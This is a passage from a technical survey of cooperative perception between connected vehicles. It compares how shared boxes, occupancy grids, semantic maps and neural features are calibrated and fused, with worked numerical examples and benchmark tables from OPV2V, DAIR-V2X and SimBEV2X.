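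Suppose the ego vehicle's box scores 0.7 and a second car's box scores 0.6, with an IoU of 0.8 between them. A third, misplaced box scores 0.9 but has an IoU of 0.4 with the ego vehicle's box and 0.3 with the second car's. The new scores are 0.7 + 0.48 + 0.36 = 1.54 for the ego vehicle's box, 1.43 for the second car's and 1.36 for the misplaced one. The ego vehicle's box now ranks above the misplaced one because the second car's box overlaps it closely. With only two boxes, the one with the higher original score always ranks first, so the result depends entirely on how well the scores are calibrated.

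Xu and colleagues tested both parts on OPV2V, with these results for AP@0.7:

| Method | Identical detectors | Same design, trained for different lengths of time | Different designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle alone | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.602 |
| Boxes, non-maximum suppression | 0.781 | 0.691 | 0.723 |
| Boxes, calibrator and aggregation rule | 0.813 | 0.750 | 0.784 |
| Features | 0.815 | 0.677 | 0.571 |

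Calibration accounted for most of the gain when the detectors differed (4.3 of 5.9 points in one case and 5.3 of 6.1 in the other). But a calibrator may be unreliable in conditions its dataset doesn't cover. For example, heavy rain or a new sensor can change how often a score of 0.9 is correct. The calibration data also contains no errors in the sender's own position, so a box with a well-calibrated score of 0.9 can still be in the wrong place.

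Later systems calibrate in other ways. Lin and colleagues use isotonic calibration, fitting a separate rising curve for each source. In *UNCAP* (2025), cars exchange messages in natural language. The system uses conformal prediction to convert a detector's raw scores into uncertainty values, using the detector's errors on a separate calibration set. *CoRA* (2025) merges results from shared features with results from shared boxes. A small network compares the two score maps and adjusts the scores at each location before non-maximum suppression.

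CoSDH uses a simpler rule. Before sending its boxes, each sender drops those that score below 0.3 and multiplies the remaining scores by a fixed factor, which is 0.8 for DAIR-V2X. In the example, this lowers the sender's score from 0.9 to 0.72, which is still above 0.7. The discount also lowers the scores of objects that only the sender can see, even though the ego vehicle has no better box to keep.

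### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Car C measures a cyclist's position along the road with a variance of 1 m² and sends it to the ego vehicle and to Car A. Car A cannot see the cyclist, but adds the report to its own list and sends it on to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle now has two reports, each with a variance of 1 m². Combining them as if their errors were independent gives a variance of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 m², but the true variance is still 1 m² because both reports come from the same measurement. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) works through the same numbers. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of the reports has a variance of (1 + ρ)/2 m².

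Collective perception messages are supposed to report what the sender's own sensors detect, according to *Collective Perception*, a study of the technique's safety. But the companion highway study notes that a sender may transmit the result of its own fusion, which can include other cars' data. Errors can also be correlated even when no car relays another's data, for instance if two senders use the same faulty correction signal for satellite positioning. In the highway study's simulation, an average of 3.4 connected cars detected each vehicle and the ego vehicle received 2.8 messages about it, so there were many opportunities to count evidence twice.

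An understated variance can create ghosts. Suppose the merged position has a stated variance of 0.5 m² but a true variance of 1 m², and a third, independent report with a variance of 1 m² places the cyclist 2.6 m away from it. Using the stated variance, the squared distance divided by the combined variance is 2.6²/(0.5 + 1) = 4.5. This exceeds 3.84, the value that correct matches stay below 95% of the time, so the receiver lists a second cyclist. With the true variance, the result is 2.6²/(1 + 1) = 3.4, and the receiver matches the report to the existing cyclist.

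A receiver would need to know which measurements each report already contains to trace the problem. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (2023) calls the spread of shared data "rumor propagation" and notes that tracking its origin becomes cumbersome in large networks. The correlations in a CPM do not help, because they describe how the entries for one object relate to each other, not how one sender's errors relate to another's.

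Covariance intersection merges reports without assuming anything about the correlation between their errors. For the cyclist, the inverse variance is ω/1 + (1 − ω)/1 = 1 for any weight ω, so the merged variance remains 1 m². This is correct if one report is a copy of the other, but if the two are independent, the true variance is 0.5 m², half the value that covariance intersection gives. With three independent reports, it gives 1 m² instead of 0.33 m². Along a single axis, if the variances differ, covariance intersection keeps the more precise report and ignores the other. It improves on the better report only if the two are precise in different directions.

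Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a tighter bound than covariance intersection for two reports whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more reports, covariance intersection is not necessarily optimal. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the method's results as pessimistic because it cannot use any independent information the reports contain.

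Knowing part of how the errors are correlated helps the receiver set a tighter bound on the merged error. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes the use of such partial knowledge as an active area of research. Split covariance intersection divides each error into a part known to be independent, such as noise in the sender's own LiDAR, and a part that senders may share. If each part contributes 0.5 m² to the cyclist's variance, the merged variance is 0.75 m², halfway between the two extremes. The method in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (2024) tightens the bounds further by also using error components whose correlation is known. A CPM sender gives only one margin of error per entry, so a receiver would have to guess how much of the error is independent.

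Merging the probabilities that an object exists involves the same trade-off. A weighted average of the log-odds, the equivalent of covariance intersection for probabilities, would leave the hidden pedestrian's probability at 0.3. That value is correct if Car B only repeats Car A's evidence, but if the two observations are independent, the receiver would miss the pedestrian again.

### Wrong class or size

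A sender often sees only part of an object. Suppose Car A sees the last 5 m of a truck that is 12 m long and 2.5 m wide, and reports a box 5 m long. The box has an IoU of only 0.42 with the truck, and its centre is 3.5 m from the truck's. An ego vehicle that sees the whole truck, but does not pair boxes whose centres are more than 2 m apart, would list both the truck and a car inside it.

A wrong class can have the same effect, because some matching methods, including the one in VeriFuse, never pair boxes of incompatible classes. It also affects predictions, since an ego vehicle that receives the label "cyclist" for a person pushing a bicycle may expect the person to cross the road much faster than they will.

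If the sender sees only part of a vehicle but measures that part precisely, the receiver can't tell from the margin of error that the reported length is wrong. The receiver can reconsider the class only if the sender included its confidence in the alternatives, which the Collective Perception Message (CPM) allows but does not require. If the message contains only "car", the receiver can't tell that "truck" was almost as likely.

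Some systems correct boxes by getting more of the evidence behind them. In *mmCooper* (2025), cars send features as well as boxes. The receiver uses the combined features to score each received box's quality and correct its position, and discards boxes with low scores. VeriFuse requests an extract of the roadside unit's sensor data around the object in question. A vision-language model (a network that interprets images and text) then selects one of several candidate boxes, chooses a small preset correction, or rejects an object that only the roadside unit reported.

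Lin and colleagues tested this on real cars for which none of the initial candidates reached an IoU of 0.5. Preset corrections recovered 54.8% of them, compared with 9.1% when the model wrote the coordinates itself. But the corrections change a box's size by only a few per cent at a time, far too little for the truck, and the test included only cars, so it did not cover correcting wrong classes. The whole process took 1.1 seconds on average over a link of 10 megabits per second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 15 m in that time, and Lin and colleagues consider the delay unsuitable for real-time control.

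### What the receiver can check

The ego vehicle can check a received box against its own view. If its laser beams pass through the place where a sender reports a car, the box is false or misplaced. This check doesn't work behind the van, where the ego vehicle most needs the message. It can also remove real objects. If a position error moves the hidden pedestrian's box 1.5 m into the road, the ego vehicle sees empty ground there and may discard the box.

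Reports of free space provide a second check. If Car A reports a pedestrian where Car B reports visible, empty ground, at least one car is wrong, but the receiver cannot tell which from the messages. The reported free space may also include ground that the sender could not see, as with the tree in front of Car B.

The receiver can use reports from other senders to settle a disagreement if enough of them can see the same area. When few cars on the road are connected, only one sender may be able to see it. A majority can also be wrong, because two cars with the same detector may make the same mistake, and one report may be a copy of another.

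Consistency over time is easier to test. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a standard procedure, in which the receiver predicts an object's next position and calculates

NIS = νᵀS⁻¹ν,

where ν is the difference between the reported and predicted positions and S is its expected covariance. In two dimensions, the result for a correct report stays below 5.99 about 95% of the time. If S is 1 m² in each direction, a jump of 2 m gives 4 and passes, while a jump of 3 m gives 9. The receiver then reduces the weight of the report or rejects it.

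This test catches sudden errors but misses constant ones. If a sender places every object 2 m too far north or keeps labelling a truck as a car, its messages still agree with each other. Tracks can also break while the object is still there. In the simulation in *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a car drops an object's track after 0.4 seconds without a detection and starts a new one when it detects the object again, so the receiver cannot simply follow the old track.

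Waiting for confirmation also takes time. Under ETSI's recommended rules, a sender may repeat its report of a pedestrian only every half second, so three reports can take a second. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle would cover nearly 14 of the 15 m to the pedestrian in that time.

### Whether features allow errors to be corrected

With intermediate fusion, the ego vehicle's decoder makes the final decision, so it could in principle outweigh a sender's error. If the sender's features suggest a car and the ego vehicle's features suggest empty road, the network can learn from many such scenes how much weight to give each. How well this works depends on the fusion layer. For each number in a cell, CoSDH's fusion layer keeps the larger of the two vehicles' values, so a strong false signal remains after fusion, and the decoder has to cancel it using the other numbers.

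The receiver cannot apply the tests above to a sender's features before decoding them. It can run its decoder with and without one sender's features and compare the results. The comparison can show that the sender changed the output, but not whether the change was an error or what caused it.

Measurements disagree on whether sharing features reduces errors. In the experiment on OPV2V with identical detectors, the score was 0.815 with features and 0.781 with boxes. The calibrator and aggregation rule gave the receiver a better way to merge boxes and raised their score to 0.813, which removed most of the features' advantage.

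In CoSDH's comparison on DAIR-V2X, most feature-sharing methods did better than sharing boxes. Six of the eight earlier feature-sharing methods had a higher AP@0.7 than the car on its own, which scored 55.5. The best of them scored 63.1, while sharing boxes scored 50.5. In VeriFuse's tests on the same dataset, however, feature sharing did worse than sharing boxes. Three feature-sharing methods produced between 3.2 and 4.8 false alarms per frame, compared with 0.90 for boxes merged with non-maximum suppression and 0.37 for the car on its own. VeriFuse used only 1,200 frames for training, which may have put networks that have to learn how to fuse features at a disadvantage.

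None of these experiments tested whether the decoder would correct a wrong class or size planted in a sender's data. The closest test used delayed data, which shows moving objects where they used to be. When Lin and colleagues delayed the roadside data by 300 milliseconds, AP@0.5 fell by 20% for boxes merged with non-maximum suppression and by 18% for V2X-ViT, a network that shares features. The decoder was therefore only slightly better than non-maximum suppression at discounting outdated data.

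## Sharing occupancy grids and semantic maps

A car can send a finished occupancy grid or semantic map instead of a list of objects. Both also cover empty areas, so the receiver doesn't have to infer free space from the absence of bounding boxes.

To merge two maps, the receiver aligns the sender's grid with its own, uses the sender's map to calculate a value for each of its own cells, and combines the two values in each cell. It doesn't need to match reports of the same object, because reports about the same patch of road end up in the same cell.

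### Aligning grids and resampling cells

As with feature maps, the cells of a shared grid rarely line up with the receiver's after conversion to its coordinate frame. *Reducing Uncertainty by Fusing Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (Lampe, van Kempen and colleagues, 2020) describes a cloud server that merges grids from several cars. Each car's grid turns with the car and has 667 × 667 cells, each about 15 cm wide. The server's grid has 1,000 × 1,000 cells of the same size, and its position and orientation are fixed. When a car is at an angle to the server's grid, each cell in the car's grid overlaps several of the server's.

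Bilinear interpolation gives each receiving cell an average of the four nearest sending cells, weighted by how close they are. This blurs small objects. Suppose a pedestrian fills one cell with a probability of 0.9, and the surrounding cells have 0.1. If the receiver's grid is half a cell off in both directions, four of its cells overlap the pedestrian's cell, and each gets (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3, so the pedestrian is lost at a threshold of 0.5. A wall several cells thick blurs only at its edges. If one grid is rotated relative to the other, the offset changes from place to place, so the same pedestrian may stay sharp in one part of the map and fade in another.

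The receiver can instead copy the value of the nearest cell. This keeps the 0.9, but it can shift an object by up to 0.71 of a cell's width, and it sometimes duplicates a cell or skips one. The receiver must use this method if a semantic map stores only one class number per cell, because averaging classes 1 and 3 would give class 2, which may be unrelated to either.

### Combining occupancy probabilities

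For occupancy, the standard rule is the binary Bayes filter, which adds log-odds. With ℓ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the merged value of a cell is

ℓ = ℓ_a + ℓ_b − ℓ_0,

where ℓ_a and ℓ_b come from the two cars and ℓ_0 is the log-odds of the prior. If both cars give a cell 0.7 and the prior is 0.5, the merged probability is 0.84. The rule assumes independent observations, so it counts evidence twice if one car's grid already contains the other's.

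A grid of probabilities can preserve weak evidence that a box detector discards. For the pedestrian behind the van, Car A and Car B could each send a cell with a probability of 0.3. With a prior of 0.1, the rule gives 0.62, the same as pooling the two scores directly. But if the receiver uses a prior of 0.5, for which ℓ_0 is zero, the result is only 0.16. The receiver then treats every value below 0.5 as evidence of empty ground, even though each car's sensors raised the probability of a pedestrian from 0.1 to 0.3.

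The filter also assumes that a cell's state never changes, which Lampe and colleagues list among its weaknesses for traffic. Suppose a cell starts with an occupancy probability of 0.5, and five scans each give it 0.2. The odds that it is occupied fall to 1 to 1,024. If a pedestrian then steps into the cell and every new scan gives 0.8, the probability takes five scans to return to 0.5. At ten scans a second, that is half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m.

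One over-confident car can outweigh several accurate ones. If two cars correctly give an empty cell an occupancy probability of 0.2 and a third gives it 0.99, the merged probability is 0.86. *Sparse-Aware Vector Quantization for Bandwidth-Efficient Collaborative 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) similarly describes late fusion as extremely sensitive to each car's own performance, because a single local error can spoil the merged result.

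### Conflict and ignorance

Suppose one car gives a cell an occupancy probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their log-odds are +2.2 and −2.2, which cancel, so the merged probability is 0.5. A cell that no car has observed also has a probability of 0.5 if that is the prior. The receiver can't tell the two cells apart, although they call for different responses. A better view will settle the unobserved cell, but the conflicting values mean that a car has made a mistake, something has moved, or the grids don't line up.

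Evidential grids keep the two cases separate. They use the theory of evidence developed by Dempster and Shafer, in which each cell has three masses that add up to 1: one for "occupied", one for "free" and one for "unknown". To get an ordinary probability, the receiver splits the unknown mass evenly:

p(occupied) = m(occupied) + ½ m(unknown).

A car with 0.8 on "occupied" and 0.2 on "unknown" therefore has a probability of 0.9. A car with 0.8 on "free" and 0.2 on "unknown" has a probability of 0.1. To merge them, the receiver multiplies every mass of the first car by every mass of the second:

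- occupied × free = 0.64, which is a contradiction;
- occupied × unknown = 0.16, which supports "occupied";
- unknown × free = 0.16, which supports "free";
- unknown × unknown = 0.04, which stays "unknown".

The contradictory mass is called the conflict, and here it is K = 0.64. Dempster's rule of combination removes it and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K = 0.36 so that they sum to 1.

| Cell | Occupied | Free | Unknown | Conflict | p(occupied) |
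|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | – | 0.9 |
| Second car | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | 0.1 |
| Merged | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Unobserved by both cars | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The probabilities in the last two rows are equal, but the masses are not.

Dividing by 1 − K can hide a serious disagreement. If the first car assigns 0.99 to "occupied" and the second assigns 0.9 to "free", K is 0.89. Dempster's rule then gives "occupied" a mass of 0.91, and the merged cell looks almost certain unless the receiver stores K with it. *Collaborative Grid Mapping for Moving Object Tracking Evaluation* (2023) gives the conjunctive rule, which leaves out the division. The cell then keeps the 0.89 as mass on the empty set, which represents the case where no state fits both reports.

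Lampe and colleagues measured uncertainty in two ways: the entropy of p(occupied), which is high for both conflicting and unobserved cells, and the mass on "unknown", which is high only for unobserved ones. In their simulation, two connected cars approached a T-junction, where the first was to turn left across an area it could not see. Once the two cars' grids overlapped, the merged grid was less uncertain by both measures than the first car's own grid. The two measures followed almost the same course, which suggests that the grids seldom conflicted. The input grids came from the simulator's exact labels, so the test showed that merging made the map more certain but did not show whether merging can correct errors.

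### Merging classes

A semantic map needs a rule for several classes. If the two cars' observations are independent for each possible class, the receiver multiplies their probabilities for class k, divides by the prior π_k, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_k ∝ a_k b_k / π_k.

Averaging the probabilities is more cautious, because the result never exceeds the higher of two cars' values, even when the cars agree. Simpler rules keep the closest car's prediction, or count votes if enough cars have sent a class.

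The choice of rule matters less than whether the sender includes its probabilities. Take a cell with three possible classes and equal priors:

| | Pedestrian | Road | Vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second car | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Multiplied and rescaled | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Averaged | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both rules select the pedestrian. If each car sends only its most likely class, the messages contain "road" and "vegetation", and no rule can recover the pedestrian from them. Choosing a class discards evidence before the receiver can combine it, just as the threshold does for boxes.

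Some networks score each class separately, since a cell can belong to more than one. *GitNet* (2022) adds the log-odds for each class and converts the sum back to a probability. It merges the maps from one car's six cameras this way, but the same sum works for maps from several cars. This rule shares a weakness with the occupancy rule that assumes a prior of 0.5. If two cars each give a pedestrian a probability of 0.4, the merged probability is only 0.31. For rare classes, the receiver needs to correct for the prior.

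An evidential map can also assign mass to a set of classes. Suppose one car detects only something narrow and upright, and assigns 0.7 to "pedestrian or cyclist". Another detects wheels and assigns 0.6 to "cyclist or motorcyclist". Combining the two gives "cyclist", the only class in both sets, a mass of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, even though neither car assigned any mass to "cyclist" alone.

### What grids keep and lose

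Grids can represent shapes that don't fit a box. An open car door or a ladder on a roof rack fills the cells it covers, and so do rubble and hedges, which a box detector may have no class for. Grids also mark the areas the sender could not see. In an evidential grid, Car B's cells behind the tree that blocks its view are mostly "unknown", so the receiver doesn't mistake them for empty ground. Merging those cells with Car A's grid leaves Car A's evidence almost unchanged.

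A grid first loses the identity of individual objects. Two people walking side by side fill neighbouring cells and form one patch, which could be one object or two. *CoBEVT* (Xu, Tu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its network, which produces semantic maps, sometimes merges several nearby vehicles. A planner that needs separate objects has to extract them from the map, which adds further errors.

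A basic occupancy grid doesn't record speed, so the receiver can't move a pedestrian's cells forward to make up for a delay. Lampe and colleagues use dynamic grids, which store seven numbers per cell: the masses for "occupied" and "free", the velocity to the north and to the east, and three values for the uncertainty in the velocity. Before merging, the server moves each cell's masses at constant velocity and spreads them over neighbouring cells according to the uncertainty. At four bytes per number, a grid of 667 × 667 cells takes up about 12 MB, roughly three times the size of a raw laser frame. They judged their system not yet viable for real-world use, partly because of bandwidth.

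Flat grids leave out height, so a branch over the road and an obstacle on it can fill the same cell. Mehr and colleagues' SimBEV2X dataset labels both flat maps and 3D grids. Their usual labelling method failed where roads cross at different heights, so they used a less accurate one near overpasses. Their 3D grids keep the height, but each contains 131 million cells, compared with 160,000 in a flat map. A cell can also belong to more than one class. In their flat maps, a cyclist's cell is labelled as rider, bicycle and road, so they store a separate yes-or-no layer for each of 14 classes.

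Grids also lose any detail finer than a cell. At a cell width of 40 cm, a child's raised arm either disappears or becomes a block as wide as the child. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Communication-Efficient Multi-Vehicle Collaborative Semantic Segmentation via Sparse 3D Gaussian Sharing*. Their cars send small soft-edged blobs, called 3D Gaussians, that start at the centres of cells 1 m wide. Letting each blob move from the centre to a more exact position raised the merged map's IoU from 52.4 to 57.2 for vehicles and from 40.3 to 46.7 for lanes.

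### When the grids don't line up

A position error shifts the whole grid, so the receiver gets a smeared or doubled car, and part of the road that the sender reported as free overlaps an obstacle. If the sender shares boxes instead, the same error may make the receiver list one car twice.

van Kempen, Heidrich and colleagues (2023), in *Combined Registration and Fusion of Evidential Occupancy Grid Maps*, trained a neural network to correct this. The network receives two evidential grids, roughly aligned using the cars' estimated positions, and produces a merged one. The data came from more than 600 simulated scenes in which two cars met, with 10,000 pairs of grids in all. The team trained four versions of the network, for position errors of up to 0, 1, 2.5 and 5 m and heading errors of up to 0, 10, 15 and 20° (in each case the range that contained 98% of the errors). A heading error of 20°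 shifts a cell 40 m away by about 14 m.

They compared the network with a plain coordinate conversion followed by Dempster's rule. With perfect positions, the plain method necessarily did better, because the correct answers were themselves computed using Dempster's rule with exact positions. As position errors grew, the plain method deteriorated much faster, and the network overtook it on every measure except the precision for occupied cells and the share of free cells found. Training had given occupied cells three times the weight of free ones, so the network marked too much ground as occupied. For recordings from two real cars, the team inspected the results only by eye.

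The experiment shows that late fusion can use either a learned merging method or a fixed formula. The network still receives only masses for "occupied" and "free", so it can shift a badly placed wall but can't recover a pedestrian the sender's decoder missed.

### Finished maps compared with features

*CoBEVT* contains a direct comparison on the camera data of the simulated OPV2V dataset. Xu and colleagues scored maps of the 100 × 100 m around the ego vehicle, with cells 39 cm wide. For a map, IoU compares the cells assigned to a class instead of the areas of two boxes. Every method in this table used the same network to turn images into features:

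| Method | Vehicles | Road | Lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle alone | 37.7 | 57.8 | 43.7 |
| Finished maps, closest car's prediction | 45.1 | 60.0 | 44.1 |
| Features, largest value (F-Cooper) | 52.5 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Features, graph network (V2VNet) | 53.5 | 60.2 | 47.5 |
| Features, CoBEVT's attention module | 59.0 | 62.1 | 49.2 |

Merging finished maps achieved about a third of the best method's gain for vehicles, half for roads and almost none for lanes. Even the simplest method of merging features, which keeps the larger of two numbers, gained twice as much for vehicles as merging finished maps did.

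The comparison puts late fusion at an unnecessary disadvantage because its rule keeps only the closest car's prediction, and the closest car doesn't always have the best view. The ego vehicle is 15 m from the pedestrian behind the van and Car A is about 26 m away, so between these two the rule would keep the ego vehicle's prediction, even though that vehicle can't see the pedestrian. A rule that added log-odds might have done better, but the comparison didn't include one. Xu and colleagues also assumed exact positions and synchronised messages, which favours both kinds of fusion.

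The finished maps were not clearly smaller than intermediate features either. A map of 256 × 256 cells with four possible labels per cell takes 16 KB before compression. CoBEVT's features took 524 KB, but the method still scored 54.8 for vehicles when they were compressed to 8 KB.

Since then, work on 3D maps has focused on sharing features. *Collaborative Semantic Occupancy Prediction with Hybrid Feature Fusion in Connected Automated Vehicles* (Song, Liang et al., 2024) extends OPV2V with 3D labels in 12 classes. Its system, CoHFF, predicts a grid of 100 × 100 × 8 cells, each 40 cm wide. A full set of 3D features for this grid would take 39 MB, so the senders project their features onto two vertical planes, which the receiver combines with its own three planes.

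Sharing features raised the IoU for occupied space from 38.5 to 50.5, and the mean IoU over all classes from 24.9 to 34.2. It also raised the IoU for pavements from 17 to 40 and for traffic signs, which a single car never found, from 0 to 16. When the senders dropped 99% of the shared features, the message shrank from 16.5 MB to 0.17 MB and the mean IoU fell to 29.5, still above the single car's 24.9. Song and colleagues did not test merging finished 3D maps. With 13 possible labels, such a map would take about 40 KB before compression, a quarter of their smallest message.

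Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthetic Benchmark for Collaborative 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, likewise compared cars that share features with cars working alone. They replayed the OPV2V scenes with labels for cells 10 cm wide, and found that cooperation helped more as the mapped area grew from 25.6 to 76.8 m across. Earlier datasets mark cells that the sensors could not see as "unknown", but this one labels every cell with a class or as "empty", to test whether cooperation fills in blind spots. A network trained on these labels cannot output "unknown", so it must output a class or "empty" even for cells that no car can see.

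The system by Hong and colleagues lies between intermediate and late fusion. It shares blobs, each with a position and scores for classes such as vehicle and road, so a blob has a meaning of its own, unlike a feature. The receiver converts the incoming blobs to its own frame, adds them to the blobs it already has, and draws the map from them all without a fusion network. On OPV2V, the system's average IoU was 56.2, compared with 49.9 for the best feature-sharing method. On V2X-Seq, a real dataset that pairs one car with one roadside unit, the figures were 60.5 and 56.5. A typical message took about 16 KB.

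These results suggest that a receiver doesn't need uninterpreted features to make a good map. But the compared systems differ in their encoder, message and merging method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sending classes. The senders also replace each set of class scores with an index into a learned table of 64 entries, and the receiver needs the same table.

The SimBEV2X benchmark of July 2026 tests maps and boxes on the same data. Mehr and colleagues simulated 258 scenes with up to eight connected cars and four roadside units, and left one of the 11 towns out of the training data. They compared a single car with two networks that share features. CoopDet3D keeps the largest value of each feature in a cell, and CoBEVFusion first passes the features through CoBEVT's attention module. The table shows the versions that use both cameras and LiDAR. A detection counts as correct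 if its centre is within a set distance of the object's centre, and the distances used range from 0.5 to 4 m.

| | Single car | Largest value | Attention first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, mean IoU | 43.1 | 42.6 | 47.4 |
| Map, within 20 m | 55.5 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Map, beyond 40 m | 30.5 | 34.1 | 38.5 |
| Map, pedestrians | 15.0 | 12.2 | 27.4 |
| Boxes, mean AP | 65.4 | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| Boxes, pedestrians | 72.1 | 87.9 | 89.1 |

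With the largest-value rule, cooperation improved pedestrian detection by almost 16 points but made the pedestrian map worse. It also made the map worse close to the ego vehicle, where its own view is best, and improved it only farther away.

Mehr and colleagues attribute the difference to how the decoders use the features. The map decoder classifies every cell, so a misaligned or badly resampled cell becomes a wrong cell in the map. The box decoder uses the whole feature map to detect each object, which dilutes the error. The scoring also widens the gap. If a pedestrian fills 2 × 2 cells of 40 cm and the prediction is one cell off, the IoU is 2/6, or 0.33, while a box with the same 40 cm error is within even the strictest limit of 0.5 m.

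Merging finished maps requires the same conversion between grids, though the benchmark does not test it, and a cell-by-cell rule has no later network to smooth out the conversion errors. Attention does not always help either. In the versions that used only cameras, which locate objects poorly, mean AP for boxes was 11.1 with attention, compared with 25.8 for a single car, and all three networks scored zero for pedestrians on the map.

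## Sharing neural features: how they are fused and what they lose

When cars share features, the receiver combines them with its own before deciding what is in the street. *HydraCollab* (2026) calls this the dominant choice in cooperative perception because it balances accuracy against bandwidth. In the simplest case, developers train all the parts of one network together and every car runs a copy, so the ego vehicle can interpret Car A's features the same way it interprets its own.

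### From one car's sensor to another car's decoder

Car j's encoder produces a feature map F_j with H × W cells, each holding C numbers, called channels. The car compresses the map or selects part of it to form the message m_j = φ(F_j), which it sends with its pose and the measurement time. The ego vehicle reconstructs the map as F̂_j = ψ(m_j) and converts it to its own coordinate frame as G_j = T_ji(F̂_j). A fusion layer then combines G_j with the ego vehicle's own map, F_i, to produce F′, which goes to the decoder.

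Cars have to compress their neural features or select which ones to send because radio capacity is limited. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V2X-DSC*, calculate that a typical feature map of 256 × 256 cells with 64 channels takes up 16 MB. Sending ten such maps a second requires more than a gigabit per second, but V2X radio offers at most about 100 megabits per second, which nearby cars have to share.

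The converted map contains zeros where it does not cover the ego vehicle's grid. *V2X-ViT* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) masks these areas so that the network does not treat the zeros as observations. As in OPV2V, the senders convert their point clouds to the ego vehicle's frame before encoding, so the receiver only has to correct for its own movement while the message was in transit.

Training adjusts the encoder, compressor, fusion layer and decoder together to reduce the error between the final output and the labels. The channels end up with whatever content helps the decoder, rather than content that someone chose for them.

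### Three ways to combine feature maps

F-Cooper (2019) used the element-wise maximum. For each channel c of a cell,

F′[c] = max(F_i[c], G_j[c]).

Chen and colleagues argued that taking the maximum of overlapping features keeps the most prominent ones and removes trivial ones. It also adds nothing to train. If a sender's 3D cell overlapped several of the receiver's, they merged it with each of them, up to eight. The rule is still in use, for example by Zeng and colleagues, who apply it at several map resolutions. Averaging is just as simple, but *Adaptive Feature Fusion for Cooperative Perception using LiDAR Point Clouds* (2022) found that the maximum gave much better results. A trained fusion layer that also used neighbouring cells raised AP@0.7 by about 10% compared with one that used only a single cell.

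V2VNet (2020) used a graph neural network. The ego vehicle keeps a state h for each car, which starts as that car's feature map, corrected for delay. It then repeats two steps a fixed number of times:

m_j→i = M_j→i · CNN(T_ji(h_j), h_i)

h_i ← ConvGRU(h_i, mean of all m_j→i)

In the first step, a small convolutional network (CNN) compares the two aligned maps, so the effect of a value from Car A can depend on the ego vehicle's own value at the same location. The mask M removes cells outside the area that both maps cover. In the second step, a gated unit (ConvGRU) determines how much of the old state to replace. Both steps run inside the ego vehicle, so the "messages" in the graph are intermediate results, and each car still sends only one radio message.

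V2X-ViT (2022) used attention, which computes a separate weight for every car in every cell. In simplified form,

w_j = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √C), and F′ = Σ_j w_j v_j.

The query q_i comes from the ego vehicle's features, and the key k_j and value v_j come from car j's. The sum includes the ego vehicle, and the weights add up to 1. Xu and colleagues trained separate versions of these transformations for cars and roadside units, because a sensor on a pole has a different view from one on a car's roof. A second attention stage then compares cells within windows of several sizes, which makes the network less sensitive to position errors.

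Later systems extend attention to more dimensions. *AFFormer* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it across cars, then across recent frames, and finally along the rows and columns of the map. Comparing each cell of a 100 × 252 map only with the cells in its row and column takes about 9 million comparisons, instead of about 635 million to compare each cell with the whole map.

### How weak evidence adds up

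Suppose that one channel responds to shapes that resemble a person, and that the decoder converts its value a into a score using

score = 1 / (1 + e^(2.2 − a)).

With a = 0, the score is 0.1. In the cell of the pedestrian behind the van, Car A and Car B each have a value of 1.35, and the ego vehicle has 0. Each value of 1.35 alone gives a score of 0.3. If the fusion layer adds the values, the total is 2.7 and the score is 0.62, which passes the threshold of 0.5. This matches pooling two independent observations, because adding these values amounts to adding log-odds.

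The maximum of 0, 1.35 and 1.35 is 1.35, so the score stays at 0.3 and the receiver misses the pedestrian. Better training of the decoder would not help, because the fused number is the same whether one car or two have a value of 1.35, and no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

Averaging preserves the difference but makes it smaller. The average for these three cars is 0.9, and a decoder trained on groups of three could learn to multiply by three. If three more cars join and detect nothing at that spot, the average falls to 0.45, and the same decoder gets 0.3 again. V2VNet's mask reduces this problem by leaving out cars whose maps do not cover the cell.

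Attention also produces an average, since its weights add up to 1, but it can give more weight to the cars that have evidence. Suppose the ego vehicle's own cell scores 0 before the softmax and each sender's scores 1. With one sender the fused value is 0.99, and with two it is 1.14. The second sender raises the value only slightly, but later layers can amplify the difference, depending on the training data. A network trained on many cases where two cars make the same mistake should learn not to count their evidence in full.

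The maximum does better when the cars have different evidence. A real cell has many channels, so if the head and shoulders activate one channel in Car A's map and the half-body activates another in Car B's, the maximum keeps both and the decoder can add them. The maximum therefore loses repeated evidence but keeps complementary evidence. This may explain why it raised pedestrian detection by almost 16 points in the SimBEV2X benchmark, despite its effect on the map.

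A single wrong value can also replace a correct one under this rule. Mehr and colleagues suggest that this happened in SimBEV2X when the network misjudged distances in camera images and the misplaced features overrode correct LiDAR features. Resampling the sender's grid added to the error.

### What the encoder leaves out

An encoder learns to keep the information that helps with its training task. Because OPV2V and V2V4Real label only vehicles, a network trained on them learns to treat pedestrians as background. Car A's laser may hit the pedestrian's head and shoulders, but nothing in its training makes the encoder keep any trace of them, and if it discards them, no fusion layer can recover the pedestrian. Chen and colleagues counted this filtering as an advantage because it removes data the detector does not need and makes messages smaller.

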